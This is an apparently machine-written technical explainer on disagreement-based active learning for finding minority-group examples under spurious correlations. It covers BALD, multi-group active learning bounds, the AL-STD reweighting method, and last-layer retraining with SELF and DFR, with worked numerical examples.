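A learner with a limited budget needs to rank the examples in the region. Suppose it has $C$ models. Let $p_c(y \mid x)$ be the probability that model $c$ assigns to class $y$, $\bar p(y \mid x)$ the average of these probabilities, and $v_y(x)$ the share of models that predict class $y$. Two common scores are

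$$\text{vote entropy} = -\sum_y v_y \log_2 v_y, \qquad \text{mean divergence} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\sum_y p_c \log_2 \frac{p_c}{\bar p}$$

Vote entropy measures only differences in the predicted class. Mean divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the models' predicted distributions from their mean, also measures differences in confidence.

A third score comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. Instead of a fixed committee, they start from a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the model's parameters $w$ given the labelled data $D$. Their score, *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement* (BALD), is

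$$\text{BALD}(x) = H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\, H[y \mid x, w]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which for two classes ranges from 0 bits for a completely certain prediction to 1 bit for a 50/50 one. The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual models. Their difference is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is how much learning the label would reduce the uncertainty about $w$ on average. This form needs only the current posterior, whereas computing the reduction directly would require a new posterior for every example and every possible label.

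For a finite committee with equal weights, the mean divergence and BALD are the same number, as multiplying out the logarithm shows. The two approaches then differ only in where the models come from. The scores for four photographs and two models show what each one counts, in bits:

| Photograph | Probabilities of "waterbird" | Entropy of the average | Vote entropy | Mean divergence or BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
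| Waterbird on land | 0.10 and 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Bird partly hidden by leaves | 0.45 and 0.55 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Blurred bird | 0.52 and 0.52 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Waterbird on a narrow stream | 0.60 and 0.95 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.14 |

The entropy of the average is the same for the first three photographs. Houlsby and colleagues criticise this measure because it can lead a learner to query noisy inputs repeatedly, even though no label would make the model more certain about them. Vote entropy leaves out the blurred bird but ranks the hidden bird as high as the waterbird on land. BALD is high only when the models are individually confident and contradict each other. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which applies BALD to photographs of galaxies, calls this "confident disagreement".

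None of these scores depends on how common an example is, so a photograph from a group that makes up 1% of the data can rank first if the models disagree on it enough. This is the main reason to expect that a method designed to reduce the number of labels needed could also help rare groups.

BALD gives equal weight to information about every parameter, whether or not it affects accuracy on a minority group. Houlsby and colleagues describe a version that counts only information about chosen parameters. To use it here, someone would have to know which parameters encode the shortcut.

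Choosing examples in batches can also waste labels. As *BatchBALD* (2019) explains, BALD was meant to choose one example at a time and retrain after each, which takes too long with deep networks, so most applications select the examples with the highest individual scores as a batch. If the pool contains ten near-copies of one photograph, all ten can enter the batch, although the first label would have made the other nine almost useless.

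### Bird or background

Suppose bird and background are perfectly correlated in the seed set, and only two candidate rules fit it, "classify by bird" and "classify by background". They disagree exactly on the two minority groups, so one label from either group is enough to show which rule is right.

If minority images make up 5% of the pool, random choice needs 1/0.05 = 20 labels on average to find one. After 20 random labels, the chance of still having none is 36%, and the learner needs 59 labels to be 95% sure of at least one. With the disagreement rule, the first image labelled is a minority image. Finding it still requires comparing the two predictions on about 20 unlabelled images, but that takes only computing time.

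The result depends on several assumptions:

- The correct rule is one of the candidates. If the annotators' labels depend on something that neither rule uses, both can be wrong on the same images and the learner will never query them.
- The learner has both candidates. Simplicity bias can lead every ordinary training run to the background.
- The candidates differ only on the minority groups.
- The pool contains minority images, even if the seed set does not.
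- The annotator is right, since one wrong label would eliminate the bird rule.
- One label is enough to change the model. This is true of a choice between two fixed rules, but a real network may simply memorise the image.

To see how much the second assumption matters, suppose the posterior gives the bird rule a probability of 1% and the background rule 99%. The exact BALD score would still rank the images perfectly, because it would be positive on minority images and zero on all others. But 95% of the time, a committee of five models drawn from this posterior would consist entirely of background models, which would agree on every image. The methods in the next three sections therefore build the second model deliberately.

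The third assumption can fail by degrees. Let $m$ be the minority share of the pool, $a$ the share of minority images on which the models differ, and $b$ the share of majority images on which they differ. If the learner picks at random inside the region, the share of its queries that go to minority images is

$$\frac{m a}{m a + (1-m) b}$$

With $m$ = 5%, $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0, every query finds a minority image. If the models also disagree on a tenth of the majority ($b$ = 0.1), only 34% of queries do, and the learner needs 2.9 queries on average to find the first minority image. If $b$ stays at 0.1 but the models disagree on only half of the minority ($a$ = 0.5), the average rises to 4.8. When $a$ equals $b$, it is 20, the same as with random selection. For a given minority share, the benefit therefore depends on the ratio of $a$ to $b$, so a disagreement region that contains every minority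 image is of little use if it also contains most of the majority.

### When every group counts

The classical guarantees cover only the average error. On data with the same mix of groups as the Waterbirds training set, a classifier with an overall error of 1% could misclassify 86% of the waterbirds on land. A learner could aim for a much lower overall error, but that may be impossible in noisy tasks.

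Two classifiers make the same mistakes wherever they agree, so on a single distribution, labels from the region where they disagree are enough to find the better one. But to compare the classifiers' errors on their worst groups, the learner needs each classifier's actual error in every group, including the mistakes they share.

The following numbers are based on an example in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025). In group 1, classifier A is always right and classifier B is wrong on 10% of inputs. In group 2, they disagree on 5% of inputs, and B is right on all of these. The two classifiers also make some of the same mistakes in group 2.

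| Group | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0% | 10% |
| Group 2, if the shared mistakes are 1% | 6% | 1% |
| Group 2, if the shared mistakes are 12% | 17% | 12% |

Classifier A has the lower worst-group error in the first case (6% against 10%), and B has the lower in the second (12% against 17%). The labels in the region of disagreement are the same in both cases, so a learner that queries only there cannot tell which classifier to choose.

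Rittler and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning*, were the first to adapt the disagreement rule to this goal. (Their own numerical example of the problem cannot occur as stated: when two classifiers differ on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their error rates in the region must add up to 1, and in the example they do not.) In their setting there are $G$ groups, and the learner can draw as many unlabelled examples as it likes from any chosen group. It pays only for class labels. Group membership is hidden when the model is in use. The algorithm starts with all candidates and repeats these steps:

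1. Find the region on which the remaining candidates disagree.
2. For each group, label a random sample from inside the region and another from outside it.
3. Estimate each candidate's error in each group. Inside the region, use the candidate's own predictions. Outside it, use those of any one remaining candidate, since they are all the same there. Weight the two error rates by the share of the group inside and outside the region.
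4. Take each candidate's highest group error, and drop the candidates for which it exceeds the lowest such value by more than a tolerance.
5. Halve the tolerance. After about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds, return the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated worst-group error.

The third step saves labels. Outside the region, the learner estimates only one error rate per group, which is no harder than estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, no matter how flexible the candidates are. Inside the region, it has to compare many candidates, but as the region shrinks, mistakes there have less effect on the total, so a rougher estimate is enough.

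With high probability, the worst-group error of the result is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value $\nu$. If $\theta$ is now the largest disagreement coefficient of any group, the number of labels is at most of the order of

$$G\, d\, \theta^2 \left(\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2} + 1\right)\log^2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;+\; \frac{G \log(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

A learner that decides how many random examples to take from each group, but labels all of them, needs about $(d + G)/\varepsilon^2$ labels, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Rittler and Chaudhuri's method replaces the $d/\varepsilon^2$ term with one that grows much more slowly when $\nu$ is small. It needs fewer labels when the candidates are flexible, there are few groups, and both $\theta$ and $\nu$ are low.

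The guarantee is theoretical and does not give a usable labelling budget. For four groups, an excess error of 5 points and 95% confidence, the algorithm needs more than 350,000 labels per group in the last round for the examples outside the region alone, which is more than 70 times the size of the Waterbirds training set. The method also has to track all remaining candidates, which is not feasible for a deep network, and it requires the group of every example before querying it, whereas the simple disagreement rule needs no group labels.

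Rittler and Chaudhuri give a method that needs fewer labels when each group has its own perfect classifier, even if no single classifier is perfect for all groups. The learner runs ordinary active learning separately in each group, uses the resulting classifiers to label new examples, and picks the candidate with the lowest worst-group error on these artificial labels. This takes about $G\,d\,\theta\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, with no $1/\varepsilon^2$ term. When the groups are noisy, the artificial labels don't reflect the noise, so the method can choose the wrong candidate. Its worst-group error is then at most $3\nu + \varepsilon$, where $\nu$ is the best possible worst-group error. If $\nu$ is 5%, this bound is slightly above 15%.

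Zhang and Zhou found that the 2023 bound can be worse than labelling at random within each group when $\theta$ is large. The bound for their own algorithms has the sum $G + d$ in place of the product $G\,d$, and $\theta$ in place of $\theta^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is at least 100 times $\nu$, which includes the case of a perfect candidate, labels from the region of disagreement are sufficient. They are therefore sufficient in the bird-or-background example as long as the bird rule is almost perfect in every group.

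They prove that when $\nu$ is at least eight times $\varepsilon$, any learner that must return one of the original candidates needs on the order of $G\nu/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case. The examples used in the proof require labels from outside the disagreement region. In noisy tasks, a learner that queries where its models differ therefore also needs some ordinary labelled examples from each group to find out which model has the better worst-group accuracy.

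## Comparing an ordinary model with a reweighted one

Disagreement between two models is a good guide to minority examples only if one relies less on the spurious feature than the other. Ng and colleagues use reweighting to obtain such a pair in their method, Active Learning via Source-Target Disagreement (AL-STD). They train one model on the labelled data as they stand. They train the other on the same data, but weight each example's loss to imitate a distribution in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the class. The learner then queries the pool examples on which the two models differ most. The researchers presented AL-STD at a workshop in 2024, and the proceedings appeared in May 2026.

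### Two models per round

The ideal query is the example whose label, after retraining, would most reduce the difference in risk between groups that share a class. This reduction can't be computed in advance because the label is unknown until the annotator gives it. An earlier method, fair active learning (FAL), estimates it by retraining the model once for each possible label of each candidate (Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan, 2020, *Fair Active Learning*). FAL measures the unfairness of each resulting model and averages the results for each candidate, weighted by the current model's class probabilities. With two classes and a pool of 7,000 examples, choosing a single query takes 14,000 rounds of training.

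AL-STD needs two models per round, whatever the size of the pool:

1. Train an ordinary model $f$ on the labelled set.
2. Compute a weight for each combination of class and attribute in the labelled set, and train a second model $f_w$ on the weighted loss.
3. Give every pool example $x$ the score $\phi(x) = \lVert f(x) - f_w(x) \rVert$, the distance between the two models' lists of class probabilities.
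4. Query the $k$ examples with the highest scores. The annotator supplies both the class and the attribute.
5. Add them to the labelled set and start again. When the budget runs out, return the ordinary model.

The reweighted model therefore only helps to choose examples. Like BALD, the score is highest when both models are confident and contradict each other.

### The weights

The weights come from importance weighting, a standard way to estimate the loss on one distribution from a sample of another. Each example counts in proportion to how much more common it is in the target than in the source. Write $y$ for the class and $s$ for the attribute. Ng and colleagues assume that the examples within each group look the same before and after the shift, so the part of the ratio that depends on the image cancels out. They also assume that class and attribute are independent in the target, and that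 each is as common overall as in the source. The weight is then

$$w(y,s) = \frac{P(y)\,P(s)}{P(y,s)}$$

where all three probabilities are shares of the labelled set.

In most of the experiments, the two classes are equally common, as are the two attribute values, and each of the two minority groups makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data. The numerator is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With $\alpha$ = 0.02, each minority example has a weight of 0.25/0.02 = 12.5 and each majority example has a weight of 0.25/0.48, or about 0.52.

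| Share of each minority group | Minority weight | Majority weight | Correlation of class and attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

With these weights, each of the four groups has a quarter of the total weight. At $\alpha$ = 0.02, a background rule has an error of 4% on the unweighted data and 50% on the weighted data. A bird rule that is right 90% of the time in every group has an error of 10% on both, so the weights make the bird rule the more accurate of the two.

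These two rules disagree on 90% of minority images and 10% of majority images. A learner that picked at random among the images they disagree on would find a minority image 27% of the time, compared with 4% if it picked from the whole pool. AL-STD instead picks the images with the largest disagreements, and its success depends on whether these are minority images more often than a random pick among the disagreements would be.

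Weighting for independence does not necessarily equalize the groups. Ng and colleagues do not use Waterbirds, but on its training set their formula would give waterbirds on land a weight of 14.7 and waterbirds on water a weight of 0.27. Waterbirds on water would then have only 6% of the total weight, the smallest share of the four groups. Weights inversely proportional to group size would give all four groups the same total weight.

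### A model that rests on four images

The CelebA experiments start with a seed set of 100 labelled portraits. When each minority group has a 2% share, the set includes about two images of each, and these four images carry half of the weight in the reweighted loss. If one of them shows an unusual face or has the wrong label, it can change the reweighted model considerably. By a common measure of effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares), the weighted seed set is equivalent to about 15 equally weighted images.

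A random seed set of 100 can also lack a minority group entirely. The probability is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, for a particular group and about 25% for at least one of the two. The formula for the missing group's weight then divides by zero. Training still works because no labelled example uses that weight, but the missing group has no influence on the reweighted model. If both minority groups are missing, the remaining weights are all close to 0.5. The two training objectives are then almost the same, so nothing systematic makes the models disagree on the minority.

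Ng and colleagues assume that every combination of class and attribute has some probability in the source, which excludes this case. AL-STD is therefore unsuited to complete correlation, and the same problem can arise by chance in a small seed set. The risk is highest in the first rounds, when choosing the right examples to label would help most. Each minority example the learner finds makes the reweighted model more reliable. The other seed sets are also safer. The 2,000 images for Coloured MNIST include about 40 from each minority group when each group makes up 2% of the data.

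### When weights have little effect

Even with enough minority examples, the weights may hardly change what a large network learns. Weights matter only when reducing errors in one group increases errors in another, or when they change the path that training takes. A network that can fit every training example can avoid that trade-off, which leaves only the effect on the training path.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. For a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models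 that had the same class weights but different random seeds. The comparison favours the first figure, because the prediction for each weighting was a majority vote over nine seeds. Still, the results suggest that two fully trained networks with different class weights may differ mostly for random reasons. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that the effect of weighting faded during training, using images from the same collection.

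Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a stronger result for linear models with more features than examples. Under the squared loss, each training step adds a weighted combination of the training inputs to the model's parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, these steps can reach only one set of parameters that fits every example exactly, so training that reaches zero loss must end there whatever the weights. They extend the result to very wide networks and show that regularisation changes the result only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) attributes the problem to the usual classification losses, such as cross-entropy, and restores the effect of the weights with a different kind of loss.

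The CelebA experiments come close to the setting of this theorem. Ng and colleagues train only the final linear layer of a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 input features in the standard version, on between 100 and about 900 images. Their two models probably remain different because training stops early, after 80 passes with a small learning rate and a limit on gradient size. The Coloured MNIST network uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, and the CivilComments and Adult Income models have a penalty on large parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that both techniques preserve some of the weights' effect. The amount of disagreement therefore depends partly on training settings unrelated to the groups. Ng and colleagues vary the minority share and the number of queries per round, but not the length of training, so it is unclear how much the method would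 weaken if training ran longer.

### The bound behind the method

The theoretical argument for AL-STD comes from domain adaptation, the study of models that people train on one distribution and use on another. Let $g$ be the correct labelling, and let $R_D(f,f')$ be the expected loss on distribution $D$ when the predictions of $f'$ stand in for the labels. For every candidate model $f$,

$$R_{\text{target}}(f,g) \le R_{\text{source}}(f,g) + \text{disc} + \lambda$$

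$$\text{disc} = \sup_{f,f'} \big|R_{\text{source}}(f,f') - R_{\text{target}}(f,f')\big|, \qquad \lambda = \inf_{f}\big[R_{\text{source}}(f,g) + R_{\text{target}}(f,g)\big]$$

The *discrepancy*, disc, is the largest amount by which the disagreement between any two candidates can change when the distribution shifts. The term $\lambda$ is small if a single candidate does well on both distributions. Ng and colleagues credit the bound to *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009), which introduced the discrepancy for general losses, but that paper attributes this form of the bound to earlier work and proves a different bound.

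Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, each minority group has a 2% share, and a bird rule is always right. The bird and background rules disagree on 4% of the source and 50% of the target, so the discrepancy is 0.46, the highest possible here. Since $\lambda$ is zero, the bound on the background rule's target error is 0.04 + 0.46 = 0.50, which is exactly its true error. If new labels raise each minority group to 10% of the labelled set, the discrepancy falls to 0.30, but the background rule's error on the labelled data rises to 20%, so its bound stays at 0.50. For a model with only 1% error on the labelled data, the bound on target error falls from 47% to 31%. Adding minority examples therefore makes a low error on the labelled data better evidence of a low target error.

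To connect this to their selection rule, Ng and colleagues write the discrepancy as a sum over groups. In full, it is

$$\text{disc} = \sup_{f,f'} \Big|\sum_{y,s} \big[P(y,s) - P(y)P(s)\big]\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),f'(x)) \mid y,s\big]\Big|$$

In the example, the square bracket is +0.23 for each majority group and −0.23 for each minority group. The sum has the largest magnitude when two models agree on all of one kind of group and disagree on all of the other. The researchers argue that the ordinary and reweighted models roughly do this, since they should agree on the majority and disagree on the minority. However, the printed formula omits a factor of $P(y,s)$. Without it, the two values become 0.48 and −11.5, which makes disagreement on the minority look far more important. With the factor restored, two models that disagreed only on the majority would produce as large a discrepancy as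 two that disagreed only on the minority. The preference for minority examples therefore has to come from how the second model is likely to behave, not from the bound.

For several other reasons, the bound motivates AL-STD but does not guarantee its performance. As Ng and colleagues acknowledge, the two trained models need not be the pair that produces the largest difference, so their disagreement can understate the discrepancy. The learner also queries the examples with the most extreme scores, which are not typical of their groups. Adding them can change the makeup of each group in the labelled data, although the weighting relies on that makeup staying fixed. Like the classical guarantees for active learning, the bound also limits only the average error, not the error in the worst group.

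The bound can also be loose. Mansour and colleagues discuss an extreme case with only one candidate model. If there is also no shift, the bound is three times the model's true error.

### Experiments on four datasets

Ng and colleagues tested AL-STD on images, text and a table of census records. They created the shift in the first three datasets by removing examples from two of the four groups.

| Dataset | Class and attribute | Model | Seed set | Share of each minority group |
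|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smiling or not; gender | ResNet-50, final layer only | 100 | 2%, 5% or 10% |
| Coloured MNIST | Digit 0–4 or 5–9; red or blue | Small convolutional network | 2,000 | 2%, 5% or 10% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not; identity mentioned or not | DistilBERT | 500 | 20% |
| Adult Income | Income above $50,000 or not; black or white | Logistic regression | 100 | As in the original data |

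Besides random choice and FAL, the researchers tested four rival selection rules. Margin queries the examples for which the ordinary model's two most likely classes have the closest probabilities. Debiased margin (d-Margin) applies the same rule to the reweighted model. CoreSet selects examples that together cover the pool well, and BADGE favors examples that are both uncertain and varied. The researchers measured accuracy and *s-predictivity*, the strength of the association between a model's predictions and the attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. A high value means that the model is in effect predicting the attribute.

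On CelebA with a 2% share, AL-STD had higher average and worst-group accuracy than all the baselines from about 10 to 500 queried labels. After that, Margin, d-Margin and BADGE reached similar accuracy, while CoreSet and random choice remained less accurate. AL-STD therefore needed fewer labels to reach a given accuracy but did not produce a clearly better final model. S-predictivity began at about 0.75 and fell under every method, even random choice, although the pool had the same correlation as the seed set. Ng and colleagues explain that a larger random sample still contains more examples of every combination, which eventually push the model towards the class. So part of the improvement under any selection rule comes from having more data.

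AL-STD's advantage was usually smaller when the correlation was weaker. On Coloured MNIST, its lead shrank as the share of each minority group rose to 10%. On CelebA, it kept its lead at all three shares when most women were smiling and most men were not. When the pairing was reversed and the share was 10%, it performed about as well as most baselines for the first 200 labels and pulled ahead only later. Querying 1, 5 or 10 examples at a time made little difference on either dataset, so near-duplicates within a batch do not seem to have been a serious problem at these sizes.

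Two further tests varied the target and the number of groups. Ng and colleagues evaluated the CelebA models on a test set in which smiling and gender were independent but neither was evenly split. Accuracy fell, but AL-STD still did better than Margin and d-Margin. They also ran a version of Coloured MNIST with three classes and three colours, where AL-STD's worst-group accuracy was almost 10 points higher than that of both baselines in the early rounds. Colour is a weaker shortcut here than in the two-colour version because each class has one rare colour, so a digit's colour makes one class unlikely but does not identify the correct one.

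The clearest figure for a difference at the end of a run comes from CivilComments, where AL-STD reached a worst-group accuracy of about 67% and the other methods about 63%. AL-STD also reduced s-predictivity by a factor of 2.7, compared with 1.8 for the best baselines. These results are surprising because a comment from a minority group with a 20% share counts only 1.5 times as much as a majority comment, so the reweighted model should differ little from the ordinary one. One possible explanation is that the reweighted model is more dependable here than on CelebA, because a seed set of 500 contains about 100 comments from each minority group.

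It is unclear which settings this experiment used. The main text gives a seed set of 500, a 20% share and ten trials, but the appendix on training gives 100, 2% and three. The captions and the low s-predictivity at the start are consistent with the 20% share. If there were only three trials, a difference of four points is weaker evidence, because the worst-group accuracy that LaBonte and colleagues measured on CivilComments also varied by several points between runs.

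### Whether the queries reach the minority

To understand why AL-STD works, Ng and colleagues tracked the estimated weight of the minority groups on CelebA. The weight fell faster under AL-STD than under any other method, which means that AL-STD added minority images fastest. But it levelled off before reaching one, the value at which class and attribute would be independent in the labelled set.

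If a seed set of 100 images includes four from minority groups, 446 of the next 800 queries, or 56%, would have to be minority images for those groups to make up half of the labelled data. If the two groups grew at a similar rate, AL-STD found fewer than that, though probably far more than the 4% expected from random choice. The researchers attribute the shortfall to noise and prediction errors, which also bring majority examples into the region of disagreement. The signal also tends to weaken as the labelled set becomes more balanced, because the weights approach one and the two models become more alike. Random differences then make up more of the remaining disagreement. Ng and colleagues suggest that the size of the region could indicate when to stop querying.

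The comparison with d-Margin gives the best evidence that disagreement itself matters, because it and AL-STD use the same reweighted model and group labels. On CelebA, d-Margin was slightly better than Margin at a 2% share, but the advantage faded at higher shares. On Coloured MNIST it was much worse than Margin, and on CivilComments its average accuracy was similar to that of random choice. A reweighted model therefore does not lead to good queries under every selection rule. For example, if the ordinary model gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.10 and the reweighted model gives it 0.90, AL-STD ranks the image highly because the models disagree, while d-Margin ranks it low because the reweighted model is confident.

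Ng and colleagues expect Margin to favour majority examples because a biased model's uncertainty is a poor guide, but the evidence on this conflicts. Chew and Wang found about ten times as many minority examples among low-confidence queries as among random ones. In *Improving class and group imbalanced classification with uncertainty-based active learning*, Tifrea, Hill and Yang report that uncertainty-based selection gave better worst-group accuracy than reweighting.

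### The comparison with fair active learning

Adult Income is the only one of the four datasets with a natural shift. It is also the only one on which Ng and colleagues could feasibly run FAL, and they first cut the data to 10,000 people. They measured unfairness as the difference in *equalised odds*, which compares how accurately a model classifies members of different groups who have the same true class. As the number of labels grew, this difference fell under AL-STD, fluctuated around its starting value under FAL, and rose under random choice. AL-STD also improved worst-group accuracy, which stayed close to its starting value under the baselines.

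FAL performed better in its original experiments. Anahideh and colleagues combined the expected reduction in unfairness with the model's uncertainty, started from six labelled examples and queried up to 200. Across 30 random splits of Adult Income and of COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, FAL reduced unfairness substantially with little loss of accuracy. Their best version first selected the most uncertain examples, then chose among these by expected reduction in unfairness, and added an example to the training data twice if its label had made the model fairer.

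The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because the tests differ. On Adult Income, Anahideh and colleagues used sex as the protected attribute, whereas Ng and colleagues used race. Anahideh and colleagues' main criterion was *demographic parity*, which requires only that a model predict a high income equally often for each group. The learner can check this without class labels. Equalised odds depends on the true classes, so FAL needs an additional labelled random sample to estimate it, and errors in that estimate can make its selections worse. AL-STD's better result on one attribute and one criterion is therefore limited evidence that it is the better method in general.

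### The price of a group label

AL-STD requires more annotation than most competing methods because it needs the attribute of every example in the seed set and every example it queries. Margin, BADGE, CoreSet and random choice do not need attributes. FAL needs them for the whole pool before the first query, and *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) makes the same assumption. The plots count one query as one label for every method, so they leave out the extra work of annotating attributes.

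If annotating an attribute costs as much as annotating a class, 250 AL-STD queries cost the same as 500 Margin queries. On CelebA with a 2% share, the methods have similar accuracy from about 500 queries on, so a comparison at equal cost could remove much of AL-STD's lead. If an annotator can see the attribute at a glance, such as the background of a bird photograph, the extra cost is small and the published comparison is fair. In medical or personal records, the attribute may already be on file, or legal restrictions may prevent its use. In every case, someone has to know which attribute is causing the problem before the first round.

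The group labels could also be used in training, not just to select examples. AL-STD returns a model from ordinary training, although the attribute of every labelled example is known by then. Ng and colleagues do not test the simple alternative of querying at random and then training on equal numbers from each group. This would use the same kind of annotation and show how much of the improvement depends on the choice of examples.

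The method takes about twice as much time and memory as Margin, because each round trains two models and runs both over the pool. Training them in parallel saves time but not memory. At ten queries per round, 800 queries on CelebA require 160 training runs. This takes little compute for a single linear layer, but would take a lot for a large network trained end to end.

No one appears to have independently replicated AL-STD. Chew and Wang's May 2026 experiments are the closest later work, but they leave out methods that need group labels and do not cite AL-STD. Ng and colleagues used image and text models from 2020 or earlier, so whether AL-STD helps with newer pretrained models is also untested.

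## Comparing a model with a regularised copy of itself

AL-STD needs group labels to compute the weights for its second model. LaBonte and colleagues avoid this need by comparing an ordinary model with a regularised copy of itself, which is either the same network at an earlier point in training or the finished network with some of its units switched off. They request labels for the examples on which the two differ most and use those labels to adjust only the network's last layer. This can work only if the network has already learned the core features, even though it gives wrong answers on the minority groups.

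### Retraining only the last layer

Most of a network's layers turn an input into a list of numbers called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. A network may misclassify waterbirds on land because its earlier layers cannot detect the bird, or because they detect it but the last layer gives the background too much weight.

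*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed that networks that rely on the background have often learned the core features too. Its method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), keeps the features fixed and trains a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. The background does not predict the class in this set, so relying on it does little to improve the new layer's predictions.

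To build the balanced set, DFR keeps every held-out example from the smallest group and randomly discards examples from the others until all groups are the same size. On CelebA this leaves 92 portraits per group, or 368 in all. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on such a set, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.1% to 88.7%. They cite 90.6% for group DRO, which uses group labels for all 162,770 training portraits. Both methods also use group-labelled validation data to choose their settings.

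An improvement this large from the last layer alone means that the features already contained most of the necessary information, which is not true of every network. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* fitted last layers to the fixed features of four pretrained models, using DFR and three other methods designed to help rare groups. Averaged over these methods, worst-group accuracy ranged from 63% to 95% across the models. With simply trained ResNet-50 features, a last-layer version of group DRO reached 65.4% on Waterbirds, compared with a published 91.4% for training the whole network. These two figures come from different evaluation sets, so the features may not explain the whole difference.

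### Choosing the examples by disagreement

DFR needs a class label and a group label for every example in its balanced set. *Selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF), the method of LaBonte and colleagues, replaces this set with examples that a comparison of two models picks out:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data and save copies of it along the way.
2. Take as the second model either a copy saved after 10%, 20% or 50% of training (early stopping), or the final model with 50%, 70% or 90% of the units in its last layer randomly switched off (dropout).
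3. Run both models on a held-out pool and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their class probabilities for each example.
4. Query the class labels of the $n$ examples with the highest divergence.
5. Finetune the final model's last layer on these examples, drawing from each class equally often.

Finetuning starts from the existing weights instead of random ones, which reduces the risk of overfitting to so few examples. Unlike the labelling loop described earlier, SELF makes all its queries in a single round, so the new labels cannot influence which examples it queries.

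The dropout version came first, in *Dropout Disagreement* (LaBonte, Kumar and Muthukumar, 2022), which described it as one-shot active learning. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it achieved about 95% of DFR's performance with no group labels in the retraining set and up to 21 times fewer class labels.

In the 2023 experiments, the pool is half of each dataset's validation set, and $n$ is at most 500. LaBonte and colleagues say that SELF requests less than 3% of the held-out class labels. This fits the total for the four datasets, since 2,000 labels (500 from each) are 2.7% of the 74,355 held-out examples. But 500 labels are 1.2% of the MultiNLI pool and 83% of the 600-image Waterbirds pool.

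### Why the two models should disagree on the minority

LaBonte and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, disagreement is higher on a minority example than on a matching majority example. Suppose both models compute a score from the same features,

$$f(x) = \alpha\,\phi_{\text{core}}(x) + \beta\,\phi_{\text{sp}}(x) + \text{other features},$$

and predict "waterbird" when the score is positive. They differ only in the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $\alpha + \beta$ is the same for both. If the final model has a weight on the spurious feature that is higher by $\delta$, its weight on the core feature must be lower by $\delta$. The other features cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other, which leaves

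$$f_{\text{final}}(x) - f_{\text{copy}}(x) = \delta\,\big(\phi_{\text{sp}}(x) - \phi_{\text{core}}(x)\big)$$

Suppose two pictures show waterbirds, one on land and one on water, and both have a core feature of size $c$ and a spurious feature of size $d$. On water, the two features have the same sign, so the models' scores differ by $|\delta|\,|c-d|$. On land, the features have opposite signs, so the scores differ by $|\delta|\,(c+d)$. Since $c+d$ is larger than $|c-d|$ when both features are present, the models disagree more about the waterbird on land.

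With $c = 2$ and $d = 1$, the ratio is three to one:

| | Weight on bird | Weight on background | Score for waterbird on land | Score for waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final model | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 |
| Early copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The theorem converts $f$ to a probability with the linear function $p = (1 + b f)/2$, where $b$ is a positive constant. With $b = 0.5$, the two models assign probabilities of 0.475 and 0.625 to the waterbird on land, a difference of 0.15. The difference for the waterbird on water is 0.05. In general, disagreement is higher on the minority example by $b\,|\delta|\min(c,d)$. This result depends only on the size of $\delta$, so it holds whichever model relies more on the background. One line of the published proof has a sign error, but the next line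 is correct.

The comparison holds for matched pairs but not for whole groups. For example, a waterbird on water with unusually clear features, say $c = 5$ and $d = 1$, would have a disagreement of $4|\delta|$ and rank above the waterbird on land. The theorem also excludes the case where both models have the same weights, which can happen under complete correlation if both copies have learned only the shortcut. It does not account for wrong labels or for random differences in how the two models use the other features.

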